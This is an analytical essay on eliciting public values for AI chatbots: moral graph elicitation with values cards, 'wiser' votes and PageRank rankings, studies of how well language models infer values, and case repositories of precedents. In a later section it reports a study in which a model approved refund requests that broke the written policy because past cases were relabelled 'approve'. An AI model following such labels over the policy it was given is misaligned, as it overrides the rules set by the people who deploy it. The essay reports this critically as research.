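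But many people do not value their rules for the good those rules enable. Someone who believes that God forbids killing may regard the command itself as the reason, and someone who defends a right over one's own body usually thinks that the right holds whatever the consequences. Reading "Her body, her choice" as a point about who lives with the consequences replaces the original claim about who has the right to decide. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether prohibitions exist to protect some further good or bind people regardless. An interviewer that asks what good a rule enables assumes the first view before the participant has answered.

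The institute partly concedes the point in a footnote to its post, writing that there is "not always an underlying value beneath a rule" and that in such cases the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the participant. The card may then be true of that person, but it doesn't give the reason for what they first said.

Taylor's definition does not make this inevitable. An attentional policy can concern someone other than the chooser, so the religious participant's card could have included "signs that a life which cannot speak for itself is at stake". That would have kept her main concern, but it would also have conflicted openly with cards about autonomy. Some of the fault therefore lies with the interview rather than the theory. This also suggests that cards may agree more than slogans partly because the interview removes the claims people disagree about.

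Klingefjord and colleagues reply that participants endorse their cards no matter how ideological they were at first. To test this, they had a language model rate each participant's first answer from 1 to 5. They told the model to count an answer as ideologically driven if it echoed political slogans and ignored the specifics of the question, made strong normative judgments about other people's lives, or aimed to persuade the reader. They sorted the answers into three groups, from not ideological to very ideological, and compared how participants in each group answered a survey question about whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Participants overwhelmingly said yes, and the researchers found no correlation between their survey responses and how ideological their first answers were.

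This is evidence against one form of the objection. If people with strong convictions had felt that the interviewer seemed to be converting them to another cause, they should have been less satisfied than everyone else. But it does not show that the cards preserved those convictions. The survey question also covered the values people had voted for, which mostly came from others, and when nearly everybody agrees, there is little variation for ideology to explain.

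The rating prompt also incorporates the disputed view, since it counts a strong judgment about what other people may do as a sign of ideology, even if the speaker has thought about it for years. The paper itself defines a statement more narrowly as ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another, which a commandment against killing does not obviously do.

The three researchers behind the moral graph study later joined a larger group to write *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which defends the approach on more general grounds. The paper argues that nobody can elicit preferences effectively without some theory of value. To find out whether a person values integrity, for example, a researcher has to ask about particular tradeoffs, such as truth against kindness, and must already understand integrity to choose them. The paper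 compares the approach to a grammar, which restricts the form of what people say but leaves the content open. It also argues that a slogan such as "Abolish the Police" may signal membership of a group or stand for a complex position on community safety, and that a system that stores only the words cannot distinguish the two meanings.

They are right that a list of unedited statements is not neutral either, but a grammar can also make some things hard to say. Edelman and colleagues themselves distinguish values from *norms*, which are shared rules such as keeping promises, and argue that AI systems need to represent both. A values card has no separate place for a norm. If the prohibition on killing is a norm, searching for a value beneath it is a mistake, and it would be more accurate to record the rule itself and the community that accepts it.

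That would not settle whether a chatbot should apply the rule to a user outside that community. A company might leave such rules out because it believes a chatbot for people of every faith should not enforce one reading of scripture. That would be a defensible political decision, but it would still be the drafter's judgment. The institute published its prompts, so an outsider can find where the decision was made, but the participants saw only a card presented as a summary of what they valued.

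### How well language models infer values

The cards' reliability also depends on whether a language model understands people's values correctly. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied this in *AI and My Values* with 20 people in their twenties, who chatted with a friendly chatbot over several weeks and sent an average of 159 messages each. They also filled in a standard 57-item questionnaire that measures Schwartz's 19 values. A language model then completed the same questionnaire on each participant's behalf, using their conversations.

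The model's scores matched the participants' own exactly about 30 per cent of the time, and came within one point on the six-point scale about 64 per cent of the time. This was better than chance, since two sets of random ratings, spread evenly over the scale, would match 17 per cent of the time and come within one point 44 per cent of the time. But about 36 per cent of the model's scores were still off by two points or more. The correlation between the model's scores and the participants' was about 0.58.

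Each participant then compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart from the questionnaire to the model's. Some of the other five had good reasons. One had misread some of the questions, and another, who was Korean, said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of a scale.

The model also tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. If GPT-4 had a similar bias, it would tend to write cards about personal choice for people who had talked about obedience or custom. Nobody has shown that this happened in the moral graph study, but the possibility matters because the method is claimed to represent religious conservatives and secular liberals equally well.

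Yun and colleagues also found that the model sometimes treated silence about a subject as a lack of concern. One participant had given his country's security five points out of six. The model gave it two, with the explanation that he did not really think about it because it had never come up in their chats. After reading the explanation, he began to agree with the model. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, in which people defer to a machine's judgment over their own.

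The moral graph interview should avoid some of these errors. It asks directly about one situation, whereas the friendly chatbot never raised the subject of values, and it shows people the resulting card so that they can object. But showing them the card helps only if they notice what is wrong and the interviewer acts on what they say. Edelman and colleagues warn that, after a long exchange with a model, it becomes hard to tell the preferences people would report themselves from the suggestions they simply accept. They are criticizing systems that store values as plain text, but the criticism applies just as well to a card that a model wrote and a participant approved.

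A blind comparison like the one Yun and colleagues used would be a harder test of the cards. A day after the interview, participants could reread their first answer and choose among four unlabelled cards: the model's original draft, the merged version, one a person wrote from the transcript, and one from a participant who took the opposite side. If many people chose the opponent's card, the interviews might have revealed common ground, or the cards might be too vague to show how opponents differ.

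## Asking which value is wiser, and computing a winner

Values cards can call for different replies from a chatbot. When a parent asks how to get a 10-year-old to do his homework, one card favours discipline and another favours curiosity. To decide which card the chatbot should follow, moral graph elicitation has participants judge whether a person who moved from one value to the other became wiser. An algorithm then uses their answers to rank the values for each moral context.

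### What "wiser" means

Klingefjord and colleagues say that a person considers a new value wiser than an old one in a given context if, after learning to choose by the new value, they no longer need to choose by the old one. This can happen because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or because it balances the old one adequately with other important values.

A father who makes his son sit at a desk until six o'clock might realise that he only ever wanted the boy to know the satisfaction of finishing something. He can then look for that satisfaction instead of watching the clock, because the new value has clarified the old one. A new value can also balance two others. Someone who prized honesty and has hurt several friends with it might learn to notice when a friend is ready to hear the truth. Her new value covers both honesty and tact, so she no longer has to choose between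 them.

The idea of clarification comes from Charles Taylor, who calls a move that corrects an error or omission in someone's earlier view an "epistemic gain". Balancing comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who calls a value that shows how to weigh two others a "more comprehensive value". The Meaning Alignment Institute stresses in *OpenAI x DFT* that comprehensive does not mean general. A value more comprehensive than "teach discipline" has to help a parent decide when to insist and when to let go. "Be a good parent" is more general, but it gives no help with that decision.

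This approach suits a consultation among strangers because people can agree that a particular change was an improvement without sharing a moral theory. An atheist and a Catholic can both think that a father who stopped shouting has learned something, without first settling whether morality rests on consequences, duties or God's commands.

The definition is stricter than the everyday meaning of "wiser", though. A father who discovers the power of curiosity may still need discipline the evening before a spelling test. Most people would say he had become wiser, even though he still needs the old value. Participants answered a question that used the everyday word, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that they may not have understood it in the defined sense.

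### Why the designers did not hold a vote

Klingefjord and colleagues reject letting participants vote for cards and giving the chatbot the most popular one, though this would be simpler. They also reject both averaging the values numerically and bridging, which favours statements supported across groups that usually disagree.

They argue that values depend on context. Two people may seem to disagree only because one lives in a city and the other in a small town, or because one is single and the other has a family of 12. Pooling their answers hides which value works where. They also argue that people's values improve as they meet new situations. A vote or an average mixes people at every stage of that learning, so it selects "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

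Neither argument counts against voting itself. The institute could have kept the knowledge of what works where by holding a separate vote in each context. And people's values can also change because they grow bitter or timid, so the designers need a way to tell learning from decline. They ask other people whether a change was an improvement and go with the majority. The method therefore still counts votes, though not on which value people favour.

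Klingefjord and colleagues compare that difference to two ways of recruiting for an unusual job. Everyone in the world could vote for a candidate, or everyone could name the best person they know and the recruiter could follow the chain of referrals. The second method might well find someone few voters had heard of. But it relies on people recognising others who are better than themselves, which is probably easier when they are judging skill at the violin than advice on abortion.

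They also considered markets and bargaining. Markets usually match two parties at a time, and in bargaining, participants have to tell each other which trade-offs they would accept, which limits how many can take part. They modeled their process on Wikipedia, where a large group works on one shared structure and eventually accepts it. But participants in their study had less control than Wikipedia's editors. Each could add a card and judge three links between cards, but a language model proposed the links.

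### How a story becomes an arrow

As cards came in, GPT-4 grouped those that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. For a pair from one group, it then answered a series of prompts about what both values are really about, what moving from the first value to the second clarifies about the first, and how the relevant attentional policies change. It used its answers to write a short story about someone who made that move.

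Klingefjord and colleagues publish the whole series for "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", in the context "when motivation is an issue". The discipline card lists inspiring examples, role models, strategies for instilling discipline and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action as things to attend to. The curiosity card lists moments when someone's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity and opportunities to guide people towards their passions. GPT-4's output described both values as really about achievement and personal growth, and curiosity as able to drive these more powerfully than discipline alone. GPT-4 then revised the discipline card's policies one by one, so that strategies for instilling discipline became ways of guiding people towards their passions.

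In the finished story, the narrator used to stick to routines and strive for achievement but often felt exhausted. Then a conversation with a friend about astronomy led the narrator to spend hours absorbed in research, without needing discipline. The narrator concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow.

Participants see the story with both cards and answer yes, no or not sure when asked whether the narrator became wiser. Each person judges three stories, which the software picks for being closest in theme to their own card. If a majority says yes, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one in that context.

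This story differs from the parent's situation in ways that favour curiosity. The narrator can pursue whatever they enjoy, but the boy has to do his homework, and he already spends all his time on something that interests him. A reader could agree that the narrator became wiser and still doubt that the parent would. But the arrow would apply to any conversation that a model classifies under "when motivation is an issue".

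The story also includes a factual claim, that curiosity leads to more achievement than discipline, and supports it with one invented case. Someone who shares all the narrator's values might still answer "no" because they think discipline works better with 10-year-olds. That answer would look the same as a "no" from someone who thinks discipline is good in itself.

### Turning arrows into a ranking

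To find the winning value in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. PageRank counts a link to a page as a recommendation and gives it more weight if the linking page also ranks highly. In a moral graph, the arrows take the place of links.

The calculation can be pictured as an endless walk among the cards. At each step, the walker follows an arrow to a wiser value with probability d, known as the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a card at random. If several arrows lead away from a card, the walker picks one at random, and if there are none, it always jumps. A card's score is the share of time the walker spends on it in the long run.

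A constructed example, not part of the study's graph, shows what this does. Suppose that B1 and B2 each have an arrow to A, that A has an arrow to D, and that nobody has compared D with B1 or B2. By direct wins, A leads D by two to one. For PageRank, let b be the score of B1, which is also the score of B2:

- b = (1 − d)/4 + d × D/4
- A = b + 2 × d × b
- D = b + d × A

The four scores add up to 1. D wins with a damping factor of 0.85, the default in Graphology, a software library for analysing networks.

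| Damping factor | B1 and B2 (each) | A | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.125 | 0.338 | 0.412 | D |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 0.197 | 0.315 | 0.291 | A |

D wins at 0.85 because it inherits most of the support that A received from B1 and B2. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a transitive vote and consider it a strength, since simply counting the votes for each value would lose this information.

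But the winner also depends on the damping factor, d, and the definition of wisdom gives no basis for choosing it. If n values point to A and only A points to D, then D wins when n × (1 − d) is less than 1. At d = 0.85, D beats A if six values point to A, but not if seven do. The drafter therefore has to choose d by judgment, and participants would have no reason to suspect that this choice existed. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report the damping factor they used, or whether an arrow with fourteen supporters counts for more than one with eight.

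One arrow can also decide the result. If the move from A to D had fallen one vote short of a majority, A would have come first. The researchers could test for this by removing each arrow in turn and recording how often the winning value changes.

The study's graph contains similar chains. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, participants thought it wiser to help users find human mentors or explore their options than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. They thought it wiser still to help users think critically about the various perspectives. Critical thinking therefore gains from judgments against the bulleted list, much as D gains from judgments against B1 and B2. If these arrows applied to the girl considering an abortion, a reply suggesting she talk to an older woman she trusts would rank below one that helped her think critically about the views she had heard.

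Passing support along a chain makes sense under the strict definition of "wiser". If critical thinking makes mentors unnecessary, and mentors make the list unnecessary, then someone who thinks critically needs neither. Under the everyday sense of "wiser", the chain can fail, because D may improve on a part of A that has nothing to do with B1. The two majorities may also be mostly different people. If eight out of fifteen people approve each move, as few as one might approve both.

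Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume transitivity. They think it holds for at least one step, citing participants' views of where their own cards ended up, and call for more research. A more direct test would be to show people a story that moves straight from B1 to D and see whether they approve of it as often as PageRank implies.

### The graph that 500 Americans produced

The final graph has 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants made at most 1,500 judgments, which is about 15 per arrow, or fewer if some of those judgments concerned moves that never became arrows. The arrows connect less than 3 per cent of the 3,570 possible pairs of values.

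Many of the missing comparisons don't matter, because they would be between unrelated values, such as one about disciplining a child and one about describing weapons precisely. But the average value has only two or three arrows to or from it, and these are divided among contexts, so many of the rankings must depend on very few comparisons.

A majority of 15 people is also weak evidence of agreement. If participants answered yes or no by tossing a coin, at least eight of 15 would say yes half the time, so about half the proposed moves would become arrows.

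The institute's first report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT*, describes a stricter rule for keeping arrows. It lists four answers participants could give: the move was a gain in wisdom, it was a loss, it was a shift to an unrelated or parallel concern, or they were unsure. The institute discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way. It also discarded arrows whose answers had high entropy, the measure of disagreement that He and colleagues used for rules.

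Suppose eight of 15 people see a gain in wisdom, four see a loss, two see a parallel concern and one is unsure. The majority rule in the 2024 paper would add an arrow to the graph. The October 2023 rule probably would not, because more than a quarter of the people see a loss and the entropy of the answers is 1.64 bits out of a possible 2.

The reported totals don't match either. In October 2023, 71 candidate arrows had enough votes for the institute to consider them, and it dropped two because people disagreed about the direction. That leaves at most 69, but the paper reports 100. A looser rule or a lower vote threshold could account for the difference, but neither publication explains it. The paper also reports that about 4 per cent of conflicts were left unresolved, while two out of 71 is just under 3 per cent.

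The choice of rule affects the institute's main political claim, that the graph finds common ground between Republicans and Democrats without any bridging formula. The claim is plausible if the institute keeps only arrows that few people oppose. But under a simple majority, eight Democrats could create an arrow by outvoting seven Republicans. The institute also searched its data and found cases in which a Republican chose one value, a Democrat chose another, and both judged a third to be wiser. These cases show that such agreement happens, but each requires only two people.

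Klingefjord and colleagues also describe the graph as coherent, because it had only one small cycle. In a cycle, people judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A, so no value ranks highest. The researchers ignored the arrows in their cycle when they combined the results. They expect cycles where a question is really about who has power over whom, and suggest that developers then build separate models for different groups or use another method, such as a vote.

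But cycles can arise without any struggle for power. Suppose a third of participants rank three values A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet two-thirds put A above B, two-thirds put B above C, and two-thirds put C above A. Requiring a majority on each pair therefore does not prevent a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Klingefjord and colleagues believe that information about how values relate to each other can help overcome such impasses, but they leave the argument for later.

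Finding only one small cycle is also weaker evidence of coherence than it sounds, because the graph has so few arrows. If someone placed 100 arrows at random among 85 values, they would expect about 1.4 cycles of three, four or five values. Random arrows would probably also create longer cycles, and the study reports none. The real arrows connect values that resemble each other, which makes short cycles more likely by chance. The result is therefore some evidence of coherence, but a graph with several times as many arrows would be a much harder test.

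### Whether experience rises to the top

Democratic procedures often have trouble using expertise. If everyone's vote counts equally, the few people who know a subject well can be outvoted by the many who don't, and if organisers choose the experts, they may overlook some. Klingefjord and colleagues claim that the moral graph avoids both problems because participants without experience can still recognise a wiser value when they see one, and PageRank passes their support up to it.

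The researchers tested this with the abortion scenario, counting women who had considered an abortion as the experts. They used a prompt to find interviews in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. It flagged 60 conversations, which had produced 20 distinct values. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in about 13 of the conversations (22 per cent). As the researchers added arrows from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

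This result covers only one value. Most of the flagged conversations produced the other 19, and the paper does not report where those ranked. It also does not report how often people without such experience produced "Informed Autonomy". If they did so just as often, its rise would be little evidence that expertise mattered. A fair test would follow all 20 values and compare them with equally common values from other participants. Until someone does that, the claim in the paper's abstract that the process "often" brings expert values to the top is too strong.

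The one interview published in full may be a counterexample. The prompt could reasonably have flagged the participant whose card became "Religious Adherence", because she said she would once have had an abortion. Her card lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth".

Having faced a decision is also different from knowing how to advise someone else about it. The people in those 60 conversations all had relevant experience, but they expressed 20 different values. Most of the participants who then judged which value was wiser had not mentioned any such experience, which is how the designers intended the method to work. But describing the winner as the experts' value implies an endorsement that most of the experts did not give.

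### Whether the stories do the persuading

The researchers call susceptibility to model bias an "obvious drawback" of the stories. GPT-4 chooses the two values, decides which one the narrator ends up with, and argues for the change. Participants may approve because the narrator sounds happier, or because agreeing is easy. Barari and colleagues found a similar tendency when people confirmed a chatbot's summary of their answers.

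If participants mostly accepted GPT-4's proposals, this would also explain why so few arrows were contested and why the graph had only one cycle. A model with fairly consistent output would seldom propose that A is wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A.

Klingefjord and colleagues defend the stories by comparing them to deliberative democracy, in which people hear each other's reasons before they decide. A story lets participants judge moral reasoning based on experiences they have not had. Afterwards, 70.3 per cent agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2 per cent agreed that they had gained respect for the other participants. These are benefits, but people can learn from a one-sided story and still judge it badly. In a deliberation, someone who believes in discipline could have answered the narrator.

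One could easily invent an equally appealing story that goes the other way. Its narrator used to follow every new interest and had a cupboard full of abandoned projects. A friend who practised the cello each morning persuaded her to spend an hour a night at her telescope, even when she was bored. After a year she could find her way around the sky, and she realised that discipline had given her curiosity direction. Many people who approved the original story would probably approve this one too.

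An experiment could show a random half of the participants a story about moving from one value to another, and show the other half the reverse. If 80 per cent approved the first story and 70 per cent approved its reverse, at least half would presumably have approved both had they seen them. Under the paper's definition, approving both moves in the same context is inconsistent, because each value would have to make the other unnecessary.

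Someone could reasonably approve both, since a rigid person can learn from curiosity and a scattered person from discipline. But that would mean neither value is wiser than the other, so the graph should have no arrow between them.

Neither the paper nor *OpenAI x DFT* reports an experiment like this. The October report describes the two arrows it dropped as "bidirectional", so participants may have seen stories in both directions for some pairs, or they may just have disagreed about a single story. The institute should publish how many pairs it tested in both directions, because the agreement it reports means much less if participants saw only one.

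The institute has its own reason to want this test. It hopes that a superintelligent AI could one day add values and arrows to the graph for people to check. It says this would work only if the AI can't make arbitrary moves sound good, people can still check its reasoning, and a series of sound steps doesn't lead to a biased or bizarre graph. Reversed stories would test the first condition on existing models.

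Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that participants' own accounts of change, taken from their interviews, might eventually replace the generated stories. In the published interview, the participant describes maturing in her faith. She describes moving towards religious authority, while the graph places a card about personal conscience above hers. Using such accounts would remove GPT-4's influence over how the change is told, but they would be one-sided too, because people seldom describe their own changes as a loss of wisdom.

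### Values that nobody can rank, and values that tend to win

For some pairs of values, neither may be wiser. Participants in the parenting scenario ranked neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment above the other. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that a parent who moves from one to the other has shifted focus to a different good rather than come to understand the same good better. Chang, whose work they use for the idea of balancing, is known for arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal.

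The researchers reply that most conflicts disappear before this point. Sometimes one side's view is a slogan with a different value behind it, sometimes the two values suit different contexts, and sometimes both sides accept a third value that balances their concerns. When none of these applies, the researchers leave out the arrow between the two values. They say the resulting graph is pluralistic and allows the model some discretion.

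But even without an arrow between the two cards, PageRank will usually rank one higher if both appear in the same context, because it scores each card by its links to other values. If a developer then uses only the highest-ranking card, as the paper proposes, the chatbot will favour curiosity or family life even though participants declined to choose between them. The developer could avoid this by keeping every value that has no arrow leading to a wiser one, and letting the user choose when there are several.

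Most of the winning values that the institute describes rely more on the individual's own reflection than on a rule, an elder or a community. Curiosity ranks above discipline, critical thinking above finding a mentor, and a personal relationship with faith above adherence to religious principles. "Informed Autonomy" ranks highest for abortion. The institute chose which examples to publish, so they may not represent the whole graph.

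Most Americans may think these values are wiser, in which case the graph represents their view correctly. The definition of wisdom doesn't favour individuals over communities, and most participants considered the position of their own card fair. But the procedure may add a bias. Each story is about one person who reflects on their experience and changes. Someone who has followed a tradition for forty years may be very wise but have no such change to describe. A bias towards self-direction, like the one Yun and colleagues found, would affect the stories as well as the cards.

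Klingefjord and colleagues say it remains to be seen how well the method works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. If people there also judged curiosity wiser than discipline, the result would be less likely to be peculiarly American. It could still come from GPT-4, which would be writing the stories in every country. To separate these two explanations, the researchers would also have to run the reversed stories abroad and have people from each country write some of them.

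## Asking people to judge cases instead of values

People who disagree about whether discipline or curiosity is the wiser value may still agree that a particular reply to a parent is good. Case Law for AI Policy, a University of Washington project that OpenAI funded in the same round as the moral graph, relies on this possibility. Its participants rate possible replies to a user's question without having to state or rank values. The question and ratings then go into a *case repository*, a collection of examples that an AI can use as precedents for similar questions.

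In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out the process and tried its early stages on legal advice. They see the process as a complement to written principles.

### Building a repository from one question

The team began by collecting *seed cases*, questions whose right answer depends on values that may conflict. It gathered 33 about law, many of them from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for legal help. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The games are free but sell extras and show advertisements, and the company collects and sells user data, as its terms of service disclose.

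Experts then name the *dimensions* of each case, meaning the facts that affect which reply is acceptable. In August 2023 the team held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, who were mostly lawyers from the United States and Britain. The experts looked at five generic kinds of reply, picked those they considered appropriate, and explained which facts had influenced them. They were to treat a reply as appropriate if they had no concerns about the person who asked the question reading it. For the game company they named five dimensions:

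- whether it operates in states with privacy laws;
- whether its advertising providers also collect data;
- whether any users are minors;
- what kind of data it collects;
- how its terms of service are worded.

In the third step, GPT-4 rewrites the seed case at several points along one dimension. A number in the prompt, n, sets how many variants it writes and how finely they differ. Feng and colleagues publish the variants for advertising providers with n = 3. The providers collect no data in the first, collect data but keep it to themselves in the second, and share it with the company in the third.

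GPT-4 also changed the owner's question, which it should have left alone. The owner in the seed case asks an open question about legal strategy, but the owner in all three variants asks specifically about privacy law, advertising law and user consent. A detailed answer about privacy suits that narrower question better, regardless of what the advertising providers do. The variants are still comparable with each other, but anyone who compared them with the seed case could mistake an effect of the new question for an effect of data sharing. The team lets crowd workers edit the variants to catch nonsensical details, but this change is easy to miss because it makes sense.

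Finally, members of the public judge the cases. Each worker sees a case with five replies and rates every reply from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm the worker, and how likely it is to harm other people who ask the same question.

Feng and colleagues report no ratings for the game company, so the verdicts below are invented. They show what the team could learn by changing only the players' age.

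| What the owner writes about the players | Reply that most raters accept |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A question about whether the game is meant for children |
| All of them are adults | A general answer about terms of service, data and advertising |
| Many of them are under 13 | A specific answer that names the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act |

Unlike a principle such as "give helpful legal information," these three cases show that a chatbot should ask about children before answering, at least for mobile games.

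### What the five templates decide in advance

The replies that participants judge all follow one of five *response templates*:

- a warning that the question may violate the content policy;
- a refusal that recommends a professional;
- a general answer that gives advice without specific facts;
- a specific answer that cites facts, such as the relevant laws;
- a follow-up question.

The team derived these kinds of reply from the styles it saw in the output of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A fixed set makes judgments comparable, because lawyers in different workshops and workers with different cases all choose among the same ones.

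But the templates mostly describe how much a chatbot says, and people often disagree about the content. The clinical reply and the religious reply to the girl considering an abortion could both fit the template for a specific answer with facts, so participants could unanimously prefer that template without settling whether the chatbot should mention her church. They see a full reply and can give it a low rating for leaving religion out, but the set contains no other specific answer for them to prefer.

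Taking the templates from existing models also limits participants to what those models already did. A lawyer might want a chatbot to answer the owner and then draft questions for the company to put to its own lawyer. A worker who wanted that could give all five replies low ratings, but the ratings wouldn't show why.

The rating questions also leave out some of the people a reply could harm. They ask only about harm to the rater and to others who ask the same question. Here those others run game companies, so the questions don't cover the children whose data the companies sell. A reply that showed the owner how to sell that data lawfully could look harmless on both questions. Raters could still call it inappropriate, but nothing prompts them to think about the children.

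The team may also exclude some cases from the repository. Feng and colleagues suggest that cases on which people take no firm stance may not make strong precedents. Removing them would make the repository more consistent but leave less guidance in the cases where a model most needs it.

### Deciding a new case from old ones

Two members of the team developed a procedure for applying past cases. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, divide it into three steps:

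1. **Retrieval.** Software compares embeddings of the new case and the past cases, and retrieves the most similar ones. In the main experiment it retrieved 15.
2. **Selection.** A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply. Lawyers call setting a case aside in this way "distinguishing" it.
3. **Decision.** The new case gets the most common decision among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, the tied decision with the most similar precedent wins.

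Chen and Zhang first circulated this work in 2023, and the published version used GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Their experiment had two tasks, neither of which involved chatbot replies. One was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, where the correct answer was what the community's moderators had actually done. The other was to predict how two groups would rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5: people who had seen toxic posts but never been targeted, and people who had been targeted. The correct answer was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number.

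The researchers recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 online workers, matched to the groups whose decisions they had to reproduce. Some worked from past cases and others from written rules, while the model did the tasks both ways. The table gives the gain in accuracy from using cases instead of rules, in percentage points.

| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
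| Toxicity: had been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These gains are large, but some are based on very little data. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, and the researchers completed only one batch for r/Coronavirus, so the human result for that community covers only ten comments.

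The design of the comparison also favoured cases. In the toxicity task, both groups had the same general guidelines, while the past ratings came from the group whose judgment the participants were trying to match. Guidelines written for everyone cannot show how people who have suffered abuse rate a borderline post. The experiment therefore shows that a group's past decisions predict its new ones better than general guidelines do. That is useful to a community that wants consistency. But if its moderators had always been too harsh on newcomers, the precedents would reproduce that harshness, and participants who followed them would be scored as accurate.

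Participants who worked from cases also gave their own decision after reviewing them, which did not have to follow the precedents they had selected. In the four groups where cases had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with rules. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from counting past decisions, and much less from people learning a community's standards by reading examples. The pattern was reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions were 20 points more accurate than decisions made with rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community differed because it tolerates ambiguous comments.

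If the decider rejects all 15 cases, the software treats them as tied with no votes each, so the most similar case determines the outcome even though the decider has just judged that it doesn't apply. Feng and colleagues propose a better approach for a chatbot, which is to add questions without close precedents to the repository as new cases for people to judge.

### How newer models use precedents

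In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave newer models both a written policy and three past cases, rather than repeating the comparison with rules. They tested separately how the facts of those cases and their recorded decisions affected the models' decisions on a new request. Most of the past cases were copies of the request with a few details changed, much like the variants in a case repository. The researchers chose requests that were close calls for one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

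In one example, a customer asks Steam, an online games shop, to refund a game because an update removed the online mode it had advertised. The customer has played for three hours, and the policy guarantees refunds only for under two hours of play. The three past cases all had stronger grounds for refusal. One customer had played for 120 hours, one had been banned for cheating, and one wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. When these cases were labelled "deny", DeepSeek refused the new request in all six attempts. When the researchers relabelled them "approve", it approved the request all six times. This has some logic, since a customer with three hours of play deserves a refund more than one with 120. But DeepSeek followed the relabelled decisions even though they broke the written policy.

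Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval rates by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna across 65 requests under paraphrased versions of nine real policies. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5 only on invented policies, where the same change raised its approval rate by 30.9 points.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions hidden, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 percentage points lower for requests shown with cases that deserved approval than for requests shown with cases that deserved denial. A request may look weaker beside stronger ones. The drop was at least partly a mistake, because it was about the same for requests that human annotators would have approved as for those they would have denied. It could have been good legal reasoning if the model had noticed that the requests lacked something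 the policy required. Even when the approved cases came with correct decisions, DeepSeek approved 44.1 per cent of requests shown with them, compared with 55.1 per cent of requests shown with no past cases.

Changing the decisions in past cases had less effect when those cases were less similar to the request. It moved DeepSeek's approvals by only 9 points when the cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, compared with 42.7 points in the same run when they were near-copies of the request itself. The effect of the facts was still 22.3 points. This would be a serious problem if chatbots treat a case repository the same way, because researchers, experts and GPT-4 supply the facts of each case, while the public supplies the verdict. For a question that only loosely resembles anything in the repository, the public's verdicts would lose most of their influence but the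 facts would not.

Deciding refunds is a much narrower task than giving advice, and the researchers tested the effect of similarity only on DeepSeek. Their models also read the cases while deciding, whereas *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) trains models to reason from cases alongside safety rules. It reports that this training made the models safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

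### Agreeing on a verdict but not on the reason

The best argument for asking people to judge cases comes from law. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on a result, and perhaps on a narrow explanation for it, but not on any deeper principle. Judges with very different philosophies can decide a case the same way, and later judges can follow the decision.

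Suppose two raters both accept the specific answer for the game company with players under 13. One thinks the owner is entitled to know the law, and the other thinks children need protection from the owner. They would struggle to write a shared principle about companies and personal data, but they don't have to. Raters also don't need to restate their reasons in a more agreeable form. The woman who said "Do what Jesus would want you to do" could reject a reply because she believes abortion is murder, and the repository would record her rating without replacing her belief with a milder one.

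The difficulty comes when the verdict is applied to a new case, such as another owner who sells data from a memory game whose players mostly have dementia. The rater who wanted to protect children would probably want the chatbot to mention the players' vulnerability here too. The rater who wanted the owner to know the law might not, because the children's privacy act doesn't apply. Their shared verdict on the first case doesn't indicate which of them is right about the second. They could agree because they left out their reasons, but those reasons determine which later cases the verdict covers. There is still an abstraction gap, but it is now between one case and the next instead of between a principle and a case.

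Sunstein recognises this problem. Any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so a judge needs a theory of which similarities matter, and analogy cannot supply one. Caputo also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described a father taking off his hat in church to teach his son to do the same. The boy cannot tell from the example alone which parts to copy.

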